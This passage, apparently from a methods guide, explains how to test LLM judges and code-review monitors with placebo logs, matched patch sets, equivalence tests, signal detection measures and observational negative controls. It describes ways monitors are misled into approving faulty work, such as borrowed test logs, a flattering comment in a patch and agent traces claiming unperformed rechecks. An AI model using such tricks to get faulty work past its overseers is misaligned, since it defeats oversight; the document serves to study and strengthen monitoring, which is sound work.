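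Jeffries wrote 40 false answers, such as one stating that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three judges, all 2026 models from different companies, checked each answer against the tool's output, which had either the misleading wording or clear wording that disclosed what was missing. The false answer and the underlying search result stayed the same, so only the wording could explain a systematic change in the verdicts.

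| What the tool's wording left out | False answers accepted, misleading wording | False answers accepted, clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| How many results there were in total | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Whether a number identified a document or a page scan | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

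For the first three kinds of error, the fault was in the software that turned search results into text, so replacing the judge would have been wasted effort. The clear wording contained instructions, such as a warning not to tell the user that a word was absent, as well as facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the facts alone would have been enough. Labelling the numbers had much less effect. Jeffries recommends that the software itself prevent anyone from using a document number as a scan number.

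The judge's instructions can also be at fault. Jeffries had two judges assess each of 46 false answers that assistants had actually written about search coverage and result totals. The experiment varied the question the judges had to answer and whether they received the missing facts.

| Question to the judge | Tool output only | Tool output and missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% accepted | 61% accepted |
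| Is the answer correct? | 98% accepted | 0% accepted |

Asking the judges about correctness instead of support made no difference when they didn't have the facts. Giving them the facts while they still checked for support helped only partly. Making both changes eliminated the false acceptances.

A company could apply the same test to its code-review judge. Suppose the program that writes the test log prints "12 tests passed" even when the run stopped after 12 of 40 tests. The investigator can add to the log that the run stopped early, then rerun the judge on the same patch. If the judge now rejects the patch, the company should fix the logging program. If the judge still approves the patch, the company should examine the judge and its instructions.

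### A matched set for the code-review judge

Comparing a judge's verdicts on unrelated good and bad programs shows how often it errs, but not what it overlooked. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo approved 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones, but those functions differed in many ways. In a matched set, the versions differ by one line, so the investigator knows what the judge should have noticed.

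Suppose a patch decides whether a customer may return an item, and the task description allows returns up to and including 30 days after delivery. Three tests check the program at 29, 30 and 31 days.

| Version | What the patch contains | Its own test log | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `return days <= 30` | 3 passed | Approve |
| Irrelevant edit | The same line, below the comment `# Written by a senior engineer` | 3 passed | Approve |
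| Breaking edit | `return days < 30` | 2 passed, 1 failed | Reject |

Each edit changes one line, so a judge can't succeed by treating larger changes as more suspicious. The investigator runs the tests on every version, because the breaking edit is useful only if a test catches it. This is worth checking, since Crupi and colleagues found that 59 of 460 problems in a public benchmark had a reference solution that failed its own tests, and another 27 had tests that a function with no real content could pass.

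The judge's three verdicts can combine in several ways.

| Original | With comment | Broken | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Reject | The judge was right each time |
| Approve | Approve | Approve | It ignored the comment but missed the failure |
| Approve | Reject | Reject | It may be reacting to any change |
| Reject | Reject | Approve | It was wrong each time |

The bottom row would count as a success for both S and R because the verdict stayed the same after the irrelevant edit and changed after the breaking one. The investigator should therefore also report how many original verdicts were correct.

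A fourth version, with both the broken line and the comment, is the best test for spurious approval. If the judge already approves the original, a flattering comment can't improve the verdict. But if the judge rejects the broken patch without the comment and approves it with the comment, the comment caused the judge to approve faulty code.

The judge might also reject the broken version only because the word "failed" appears in its log. To check this, the investigator can rename one of the original version's passing tests to `test_failed_delivery`. The log will then contain the word even though every test passed, and the judge should still approve.

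## Running the test and reading the numbers

A matched set shows what one change does to one patch. To estimate how often a judge approves without good reason, an investigator has to repeat the comparison over many patches, and has to make most of the decisions before seeing any verdicts. For the code-review judge and its borrowed logs, the work might run in this order:

1. Name the suspected cause. "The judge approves because a tidy log is present" is specific enough to test. "The judge is too lenient" is not.
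2. Write down the expected verdict and the tolerated rate. With a borrowed log the judge should never approve, but the company might accept a true rate of up to 5%.
3. Freeze the judge's configuration, including the software that serves the model.
4. Put the runs in random order.
5. Run every patch in every condition, with its own log, a borrowed log and no log. Add patches with real failures in their logs as positive controls.
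6. Send some prompts twice, unchanged, to measure the judge's noise.
7. Count refusals and unreadable replies separately from verdicts.

The first two steps guard against bias toward a passing result. A company that tests its own judge wants it to pass, and Eggers and colleagues warn that researchers in this position may adjust a placebo test until the result is insignificant, a practice called null-hacking. Registering the plan beforehand makes this harder. An investigator who sets a limit later should say so. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) did this in *JudgeSense*, where they fixed their main measure in advance but labelled several thresholds as chosen after the first results had arrived.

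### Noise and unusable replies

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether 25 judges kept their verdicts when the instructions were reworded. Each judge saw each item twice with each wording, so the researchers could subtract the verdict changes that occurred even when the wording stayed the same, as Lukassen and colleagues did.

A very noisy judge can look robust because its agreement with itself is already low and has less room to fall. When the researchers called Claude Haiku directly, it repeated 99.8% of its ratings of how well summaries held together, but only 79.2% after rewording, a loss of 20.6 points. When they ran it through an agent harness, software that manages a model's work on longer tasks, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%. The apparent loss shrank to 12.4 points even though the judge had become less consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret a result if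 the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. The harness result is also a reason to measure noise in the software the company uses.

Unusable replies need their own count because they may be more common in one condition than in another. In one run reported in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, a version of Devstral Small 2 wrapped some replies in formatting that the parser did not accept. It did this in 188 of 306 replies with the neutral prompt but only 23 of 306 with the strict one. Dropping those replies would have left very different sets of items for the two prompts. The researchers had set a limit of 1% for invalid replies, so they reported no result for this judge. Changing the parser to accept the formatting would have created a different judge, which they would have had to test from the start.

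Below that limit, they counted an invalid reply as a failure in both the negative and the positive control. This is a sensible worst-case assumption, but a company should also check whether its live system lets a patch through after an invalid reply, because the reply then has the same effect as an approval.

### The upper limit after a clean run

Suppose the judge approves none of the n patches with borrowed logs. If each patch independently has the same chance p of a wrong approval, the chance of seeing no wrong approvals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

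upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 102, the bound is 2.9%. An investigator needs 59 clean results to bring it below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%. With only 20 clean results, the true rate could still be almost 14%.

The calculation explains why the dark current researchers could not certify gpt-oss. The judge picked a winner in two of 102 pairs of identical answers, a rate of 2.0%. The upper bound was 6.0%, above their limit of 5%. With only one false preference, the bound would have been 4.6% and the judge would have passed. The 102 items were too few to rule out a true rate above 5%, but the result does not show that the rate is that high.

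The bound depends heavily on the assumption that results are independent. In another of the study's experiments, judges compared identical programs in 96 coding tasks and made no mistakes, which gives a bound of 3.1%. But the tasks came from eight templates with 12 settings each. If a judge always treated the 12 versions of a template alike, there would be only eight independent results, and the bound would be 31%. The researchers therefore make no claim about coding tasks in general. For the code-review judge, patches should come from many projects and authors.

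### A trial with 200 faulty patches

Suppose an investigator has 200 faulty patches that pass their own tests because the tests miss the defect. The judge reviews each patch twice, once with the patch's own log and once with a borrowed log that serves as placebo evidence.

| | Approved with borrowed log | Rejected with borrowed log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved with own log** | 110 | 60 | 170 |
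| **Rejected with own log** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge had no legitimate ground for any of its 120 approvals with a borrowed log. Its 60% approval rate on this control was far above the tolerated 5%, so it failed.

The four cells point to different problems:

- The 110 patches approved both times are the most worrying. The judge approved them whether or not the log had anything to do with the patch. Some other cause, such as the presence of a log or the look of the code, was enough.
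- The 60 approved only with their own log suggest that the judge read the log. These are false acceptances too, but the fault may lie with the tests, and better tests might prevent them.
- The 10 approved only with the borrowed log have no good explanation except chance or something peculiar to those logs. If rerunning unchanged prompts also produces about 10 such changes in each direction, they are probably noise, and so are about 10 of the 60.
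- The judge rejected the remaining 20 both times, which was right.

These counts give only bounds on how many of the 170 approvals were spurious, because a patch may have been approved for different reasons in the two runs.

The contents of the log raised the approval rate by (60 − 10)/200, or 25 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain a difference between paired results. It uses only the pairs in which the verdict changed. If it made no difference which log the judge saw, the 70 changes should split about evenly between the two directions, like 70 coin tosses. With b and c for the two kinds of change, the version in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which includes a small correction for working with whole numbers, is

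χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|60 − 10| − 1)² / 70 = 34.3

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value of at least 34.3 would occur by chance about five times in a billion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends reporting the size of the difference with the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each count of changes and two to the total before applying the usual formula. Here the interval runs from 17 to 32 points. For samples below 100, Arawjo advises against the popular bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, because its intervals were too narrow in nearly all of the simulations.

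The significant difference shows that the log's contents influenced some verdicts, but it does not mean that the judge passed. McNemar's formula does not use the 110 or the 20. Swapping them would leave χ² at 34.3, but the judge would have approved only 30 patches with a borrowed log instead of 120. The investigator should therefore always report all four cells.

### How many patches to test

The number of patches needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how often verdicts change. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for paired results:

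N = (2.80 σ / δ)²

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The factor 2.80 gives a test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. For approve-or-reject verdicts, σ² is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes, minus δ². If 15% of verdicts change, the investigator needs about 110 patches to detect a difference of 10 points and about 460 to detect one of 5 points. With 200 patches, the smallest difference the test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 7.5 points.

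Sample-size calculators designed for unpaired groups can give misleading results here. Kotawala considered two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their results. The correct sample size was 1,028 items, but a common shortcut for adapting the output of unpaired calculators gave 515. Applying the shortcut to the output of G*Power or R's pwr package, both standard tools, led to this error.

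Averaging repeated reviews of each patch also helps, because it reduces the judge's noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the smallest difference that a paired comparison on 164 questions could detect was about 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs lowered this to between 2 and 4. However, repeated reviews do not make up for a narrow choice of patches.

Significance depends on how the changes split between the two kinds, as well as on how many there are. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested ways to reduce judges' biases on 400 items and estimated that each comparison needed roughly 40 to 50 changed results to reach significance. But if 45 results change, a 30 to 15 split gives a χ² of 4.4, which is significant, while a 25 to 20 split gives 0.4, which is not.

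### No significant difference is not no difference

The company hopes to find no difference when it compares a borrowed log with no log. But a small test will often find no significant difference even when one exists. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the smallest effect they could reliably have detected for each of their results. In 36 of the 87 results they were willing to interpret, the estimated effect was smaller than that, and they call these results "uninformative rather than null".

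An equivalence test assumes that the true difference, θ, is at least as large as a margin m in either direction, rather than zero. The margin is set in advance. The investigator runs two one-sided tests, one against θ ≥ m and one against θ ≤ −m, and concludes that the difference is smaller than the margin only if both hypotheses are rejected. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as the whole 90% confidence interval lying between −m and m. The table shows three invented trials with a margin of 5 points.

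| Patches | Approved only with borrowed log | Approved only with no log | Difference | McNemar p | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 2 | 10 points | 0.29 | −3 to 22 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 30 | 25 | 0.5 points | 0.59 | −0.7 to 1.7 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 350 | 250 | 1 point | Below 0.001 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes |

By McNemar's test alone, the first judge looks fine and the third looks biased. Under the rule used here, which is similar to Lukassen and colleagues', the first trial is too noisy to show that the first judge is unbiased, and the effect in the third is too small to count against that judge.

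Choosing the margin is the hard part. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) uses a default of 0.36 standard deviations, taken from Hartman and Hidalgo, two political scientists who promoted equivalence tests. For a judge that approves half of what it sees, this would be 18 points, which few companies would call negligible. It is better to base the margin on how much harm the extra approvals would do. An investigator who cannot settle on a margin can report the smallest one that the data support, as *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) does, also following Hartman and Hidalgo. This margin is the distance from zero to the furthest end of the interval, so the three trials would support margins of 22, 1.7 and 1.4 points.

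Eggers and colleagues think equivalence tests are a reasonable way to address the misreading of weak tests, but point out that an imprecise test provides little information under either approach.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out how far a placebo test should change someone's mind. Let H₀ be the hypothesis that the judge is free of the suspected fault, and H₁ the hypothesis that it has the fault. A sound judge fails the test with probability p₀ and a faulty one with probability p₁, the test's power. After x failures in n independent tests, the odds that the judge is sound are

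Pr(H₀ | results) / Pr(H₁ | results) = [Pr(H₀) / Pr(H₁)] × [p₀ˣ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ˣ] / [p₁ˣ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ˣ]

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test, and the second is the weight of the evidence. The table applies the formula to a single test by someone who began with even odds.

| | Powerful test (p₀ = 0.05, p₁ = 0.90) | Weak test (p₀ = 0.05, p₁ = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| A pass multiplies the odds by | 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 | 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06 |
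| Chance that the judge is sound after a pass | 90% | 51% |
| A failure multiplies the odds by | 0.05 / 0.90 = 0.056 | 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 |
| Chance that the judge is sound after a failure | 5% | 33% |

Passing the weak test is almost worthless. Three passes in a row would raise the chance that the judge is sound only to 54%.

The starting odds also matter. Someone who was 90% sure that the judge was sound should still give it a one-in-three chance of being sound after it fails the powerful test. One failure among several tests may not count against the judge. If five tests each have a power of 0.5 and the judge fails only one, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of 1.3, because the four passes outweigh the failure.

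Social scientists can rarely estimate p₁, so Eggers and colleagues treat the formula as a guide to reasoning. Someone testing an AI judge may be able to estimate it by telling a copy of the judge to approve patches with a log, either always or some of the time, and measuring how often the planned test detects this behavior.

### Several controls at once

An investigator who runs many controls should expect some false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a sound judge has a 40% chance of failing at least one. *Judging the Judges* reports seven McNemar tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. If those tests were independent and none of the methods had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be 30%.

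Holm's procedure limits this risk. The investigator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Only the results before that point count as significant.

Holm's procedure also limits the risk of wrongly clearing a judge. In the dark current study, the null hypothesis was that a judge chose between identical answers at least 5% of the time. If the rate were exactly 5%, a judge would make no mistakes in 96 tasks with probability 0.95⁹⁶, or 0.0073. The researchers tested six combinations of judge and prompt, so the adjusted p-value for a perfect result was six times that, or 0.044. With a seventh combination it would have been 0.051, and none of the perfect results would have been significant at the 0.05 level. An investigator who plans many controls therefore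 needs more items in each.

Results from judges made by the same vendor may not be independent, because those models tend to share training data and methods. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges from only eight vendors. When they treated the judges as independent, rewording had a practically important effect on all four tasks, but they could establish such an effect on only two after allowing for the shared vendors.

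### Sensitivity and criterion

A drop in wrong approvals can mean that a judge has become better at telling good work from bad, or only that it rejects more of everything. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately.

Treat a faulty output as the signal and a rejection as its detection. Let H be the share of faulty outputs that the judge rejects (hits) and F the share of correct outputs that it rejects (false alarms). The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The usual formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

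d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

D-prime (d′) measures how well the judge separates faulty outputs from correct ones, with 0 meaning not at all. A positive criterion (c) means that the judge needs a lot of evidence before it rejects an output, and a negative c means that it rejects readily. This assumes that rejection counts as the detection; counting approval instead would reverse the sign of c but leave d′ the same.

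The lenient judge described earlier approved 96% of correct outputs and rejected only 25% of wrong ones, so H = 0.25 and F = 0.04, which gives d′ = 1.08 and c = 1.21. It can tell correct outputs from wrong ones to some extent, but its lenient criterion leads it to approve most of the wrong ones. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion of 0, it would reject about 70% of wrong outputs and 30% of correct ones.

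Changing the prompt can shift the criterion substantially while having little effect on d′. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion by 1.19 on average, but changed d′ by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. In a third of the comparisons, the criterion did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share was stated.

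Sensitivity and criterion are not always separate. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, changed both in three small models. The formulas above also assume that the evidence varies equally for faulty and correct outputs. This assumption never held in Cacioli's data, which concerned the models' confidence in their own answers. When it fails, moving the criterion can change d′ even if the judge's ability stays the same, so it is best to report H and F alongside d′ and c.

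### Traces that made overseers harsher

Agents often hand over their work with a procedural trace, an account of the steps they say they took. A judge might approve wrong work because the trace sounds thorough. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with five AI overseers and 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as being cheap and having good service. The recommendation either met all of them or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the overseer had a customer review that revealed the violation.

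The researchers varied only the trace and kept the recommendation and the reviews the same. The overseer saw either no trace, a four-step summary, or a detailed account covering each requirement. The most elaborate version also claimed that the assistant had rechecked a particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, that was the requirement it broke. The table pools results from the five overseers for the runs in which the reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

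| Trace | Accuracy | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with claimed recheck | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The traces made the overseers reject more correct recommendations but did not lead them to approve wrong ones. The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no trace and 96% with the most elaborate one, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rose by about 10 points.

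Chen and colleagues conclude that the whole loss of accuracy came from the criterion. The shift towards rejection is clear, but the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker. When an overseer catches every error, the hit rate H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so researchers apply a correction, such as replacing H with (hits + 0.5)/(N + 1), where N is the number of faulty items. With about 285 wrong recommendations per row, all caught, the correction gives an H of 0.998 and a d′ of about 2.7. Twice as many, all caught, would have given a d′ of about 2.9, so d′ here partly depends on the size of the experiment. Testing whether a trace can hide a less obvious fault would also require harder errors.

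Part of the problem was how the researchers presented the evidence. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, a stated reason was that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When the researchers added the restaurant's name to each review, this reason disappeared, and Qwen's rejection rate for correct recommendations with the most elaborate trace fell from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, the three overseers from outside Anthropic rejected more correct recommendations as the traces grew more detailed.

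Two language models sorted the overseers' reasons into categories, and people checked a sample of 103. For investigators who sort a judge's explanations this way, high agreement between models and people is not enough on its own. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced false positives in later statistical tests but did not eliminate them. Arawjo recommends correcting the statistics with a random sample of human labels.

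### A repair that only moves the criterion

In an invented example, a company's judge approves 170 of 200 faulty patches and 196 of 200 correct ones. The company tries two repairs. One adds "be strict" to the prompt, and the other requires the judge to name the test that exercises each changed line before it gives a verdict.

| | Faulty patches approved | Correct patches approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
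| Before | 170 of 200 | 196 of 200 | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| "Be strict" | 100 of 200 | 169 of 200 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Name the test | 100 of 200 | 196 of 200 | 2.05 | 1.03 |

Both repairs prevent 70 wrong approvals, so they would score the same on a test with only faulty patches. But the strict prompt also rejects 27 more correct patches and leaves d′ unchanged. The judge is no better at telling correct patches from faulty ones; it just approves fewer of both. Similarly, the stricter prompt in the dark current study turned false preferences into missed differences.

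A strict prompt would probably also reduce approvals with borrowed logs, and so appear to fix the fault that the negative control revealed. To check this, the investigator should rerun the positive controls, including correct patches with valid logs, after every repair.

Moving the criterion may still be worthwhile. If approving a faulty patch costs the company ten units and rejecting a correct one costs one unit, the strict prompt saves 700 units on these 400 patches and adds 27. If nine out of ten patches are correct, the strict prompt would, at the same rates, prevent 35 wrong approvals per 1,000 patches and add about 122 wrong rejections, saving 350 units and adding about 122. With that mix of patches, it would do more harm than good if both errors cost the same.

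The dark current study notes that claiming a repair left discrimination unchanged requires a separate equivalence test, with a margin for sensitivity set in advance. Similar values of d′ before and after the repair do not prove it, just as a non-significant McNemar test does not prove that a log has no influence.

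## Testing a monitor from its past decisions

A company cannot always rerun its monitor, because the provider may have retired the model or the company may have deleted the customer data it processed. Often only a record of past decisions remains. For a code-review monitor, the record might list each patch's author (a person or a coding agent), the type of task, the length of the explanation attached to the patch, and the verdict. Nobody assigned the explanations at random, so the investigator must account for confounding, which randomised reruns avoid.

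### Why longer explanations may deserve more approvals

If the monitor approved patches with long explanations more often, the length may have influenced it, or those patches may have been better. In an invented record, the monitor approves 95% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones, regardless of explanation length.

| | Long explanation | Short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 900 | 600 |
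| Wrong patches | 100 | 400 |
| Correct patches approved | 855 | 570 |
| Wrong patches approved | 40 | 160 |
| Approval rate | 89.5% | 73.0% |

The approval rates differ by 16.5 points, although length has no effect on the verdict. Approval rates can also differ by author or task type without either affecting the verdict, since some authors write better code and some tasks are easier. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends harder questions to a larger model, making that model look worse than it is.

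A causal graph draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here, the first route is the arrow from the length of the explanation to approval, which is the effect being tested. A second route starts from the author's care, which produces both longer explanations and better code, which wins approval. A third starts from the difficulty of the task, since a hard task may need a longer explanation and also lead to more mistakes. The raw correlation between length and approval mixes all three. If the company recorded difficulty, the investigator can close the third route by comparing equally difficult tasks, but the second stays open because nobody recorded care.

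A longer record would not help. If a judge favours long responses and there are no unbiased human labels, Frauen and colleagues note, more verdicts only make the biased estimate more precise. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a version of this for a panel of judges. In their model, the judges' scores x depend on an output's quality q and an irrelevant feature c, such as length:

x = uq + vc

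Here u lists how strongly each judge responds to quality, q, and v lists how strongly each responds to the irrelevant feature, c. Shin and Sala assume that q and c are independent and follow the same normal distribution, and that u and v are perpendicular and equally long. Swapping u and v then leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so an investigator cannot tell which of the two corresponds to quality, even with unlimited scores. The investigator needs outside knowledge, and a negative control provides it because a particular causal link is known not to exist.

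### A control outcome and a control exposure

*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) defines a negative-control outcome as an outcome that the exposure cannot affect, and a negative-control exposure as an exposure that cannot affect the outcome.

Their running example is influenza vaccination. In one study they review, vaccinated older people had an 18% lower risk of hospitalisation for influenza, but also a 17% lower risk of hospitalisation for injuries. Injuries are a negative-control outcome because the vaccine cannot prevent them. A history of annual check-ups could be a negative-control exposure because it reflects how well people look after their health but is unlikely to cause a hospital stay for influenza.

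For the monitor, the exposure is the length of the explanation and the outcome is approval. A possible control outcome is whether the patch passed an automatic security scan that reads only the code. A possible control exposure is the length of an explanation the monitor never saw, which the same author wrote for an earlier patch in another project.

| | Control outcome: security scan | Control exposure: earlier explanation |
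|---|---|---|
| What the investigator checks | Whether patches with longer explanations pass the scan more often | Whether a longer earlier explanation predicts approval, among patches whose current explanations are equally long |
| No-effect condition | Holds if authors write the explanation before they see the scan result | Holds if the monitor keeps no memory of authors |
| Shared-bias condition | Holds for care if careful authors write code with fewer security faults | Holds for the author's care, but not for the difficulty of the current task |

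Authors who write long explanations tend to do so every time, so the length of an earlier explanation could predict approval simply because it predicts the length of the current one. The second check therefore has to compare current patches whose explanations are equally long. The control explanation should also be written before the verdict, since an author whose patch was rejected may write more next time.

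If either control shows a link, length may explain part of the gap in approvals, but the investigator should not attribute the whole gap to it. Even if the earlier explanation shows no link, task difficulty may confound the comparison.

The investigator should therefore write down which bias each control is meant to detect and why the control should share it. In a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, cited by Bots and colleagues, 43.5% did not specify the type of bias and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

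### Coston's test of discriminant validity

Some monitors record a score as well as a verdict for each output, so the investigator can check what the scores predict best. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a test for algorithms that predict yes-or-no outcomes. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not capture something it is not supposed to measure. The investigator can use the test to check whether the scores predict an acceptable measure of the target better than an impermissible one. For the monitor, the acceptable measure might be whether the company later had to undo the patch, and the impermissible one whether the explanation was long.

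The test has five steps:

1. **Choose the measures.** There can be several acceptable ones, because the real target is often impossible to observe.
2. **Calibrate the scores.** On data set aside for this purpose, fit a separate curve for each measure that converts a score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(As + B)). This method is called Platt scaling.
3. **Calculate the losses.** For each case and each measure, the loss is larger the further the probability was from what happened. Log loss, for example, is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the actual result.
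4. **Compare the losses.** With one acceptable measure, subtract its loss from the impermissible measure's loss in each case, and use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences tend to be positive. With several, rank the losses within each case and average the rank of the impermissible measure. Then shuffle the losses among the measures within each case many times to find out how often chance produces so high an average.
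5. **Correct for multiple tests.** If there are several impermissible measures or algorithms, apply Holm's procedure.

A small p-value means the monitor passes, because the null hypothesis is that the scores predict the impermissible measure at least as well as the acceptable one.

Coston applied the test to a model that used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would have above-median first-year grades. The acceptable measures were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The acceptable measure there was re-arrest within two years, which Coston used only for illustration because arrests are a poor measure of crime.

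| Algorithm | Impermissible measure | p-value | Discriminant validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school model | Gender | About 0 | Established |
| Law-school model | Race | About 1 | Not established |
| COMPAS | Age under 25 | About 1 | Not established |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.0255 | Not established |

In the law-school data, race had the lowest loss of the four measures for 91% of students, and gender for 2.4%. Validity was also not established for a version of the model trained to hide race. The COMPAS result for race narrowly missed Holm's threshold of 0.025, but would have passed as a single test at the 5% level.

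Coston treats a failure to establish validity as inconclusive. The test limits the chance of passing a bad algorithm but not the chance of failing a good one, which may be high in a small sample. Concluding that an algorithm is probably bad because it failed would confuse the probability that a bad algorithm fails with the probability that a failed algorithm is bad. After a failure, Coston first recommends collecting more data.

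Unequal base rates are another reason for caution. About 93% of the law students were white, but only about half had above-median grades. Coston calibrates the scores partly to deal with this difference, and without calibration the law-school model would have passed the test for race. But calibration does not make the losses comparable. A calibrated score with no information about race would give every student a 93% chance of being white. Its log loss would be 0.07 for each white student, compared with 0.69 for an even guess about grades, so race would appear better predicted than grades for 93% of students.

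The law-school model predicted race well, with an AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the concern about it stands. Another test in Coston's appendix is harder to defend. It used high family income, which applied to about 8% of applicants, as the impermissible measure. The model's AUC was only 0.54 for income, compared with 0.65 for grades, yet income had the lower loss for 92% of observations and the test did not establish validity.

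The same problem could produce a false pass for a monitor. If the company undoes only 5% of patches and half of the explanations count as long, the loss for predicting whether a patch was undone will be low even if the scores contain no information about it. The investigator can avoid this by counting only the longest 5% of explanations as long, so that both measures have the same base rate.

### Estimating bias from many controls

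Finding one control that shares exactly the right bias is hard. Schuemie argues in *Method Validity* that the true pattern of confounding is unknowable and that a perfectly matched control probably does not exist. Empirical calibration instead uses many negative controls to estimate how large the bias tends to be. Schuemie's rule of thumb is 50 to 100.

Each control's true effect is zero, so its estimate consists of bias and sampling error. The method assumes that the biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimates both after allowing for sampling error. The main estimate, θ̂, has its own standard error, τ. The usual test divides θ̂ by τ, while the calibrated test uses

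z = (θ̂ − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

For the monitor, the controls could be 50 automatic checks that read only the code. For each check, the investigator calculates how much more often patches with long explanations passed than patches with short ones. In an invented example, these differences show a mean bias of 4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3. The monitor in this example approved patches with long explanations 10 points more often, with a standard error of 2.

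| | Calculation | z | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 10 / 2 | 5.0 | Below 0.000001 |
| Calibrated test | (10 − 4) / √(9 + 4) | 1.7 | 0.10 |

After calibration, a 10-point gap is not especially surprising because the bias alone could plausibly produce it, even though the usual test seems to show conclusively that length affects approval. A longer record would reduce τ but not σ, so z would be only 2.0 even with unlimited data.

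The controls should be largely independent, so two nearly identical code checks should not count as two controls. The crucial assumption is that the bias in the main comparison comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls. This is doubtful here, because the monitor judges the whole patch while each check covers one property. If care affects approval more than it affects any single check, the calibration will understate the bias.

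*A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) used the method on a large scale to compare treatments for depression. Of 2,570 comparisons with enough data in four insurance databases, 58% had estimates that varied little between databases before calibration, and 83% did afterwards.

The method failed to reproduce one well-established finding. Five randomised trials had found fewer sexual side effects with the antidepressant bupropion than with certain other drugs. In the insurance records, these side effects appeared more common with bupropion, even after calibration. In one database, the calibrated rate of decreased libido was 43% higher with bupropion than with sertraline. Schuemie and colleagues suggest that the patients who received bupropion already differed in ways the records did not capture. The controls evidently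 did not represent that bias well enough for calibration to remove it.

Calibration also has a drawback even when its assumptions hold. It reduces false positives but increases false negatives, as Bots and colleagues note, so an investigator who uses it to test a monitor is more likely to miss a real effect of length.

### Correcting an estimate with two controls

An investigator who has both a control outcome and a control exposure can try to remove the bias from the estimate. Shi and colleagues explain the method with two regressions. For the monitor, one regression would predict approval and the other would predict passing the security scan, each using the lengths of the current and earlier explanations. The table gives invented results.

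| Change for each 100 extra words | Current explanation | Earlier explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 10 points | 3 points |
| Chance of passing the scan | 4 points | 2 points |

Only the 10 points can include an effect of the current explanation on approval. The other three figures should reflect confounding alone. The bias is 4 points for the scan, but it may be larger for approval, because the author's care may affect approval more. We can convert one bias to the other using the earlier explanation, whose link with approval is 3/2 times its link with the scan. The bias in approval is then 4 × 3/2 = 6 points, which leaves an effect of 10 − 6 = 4 points.

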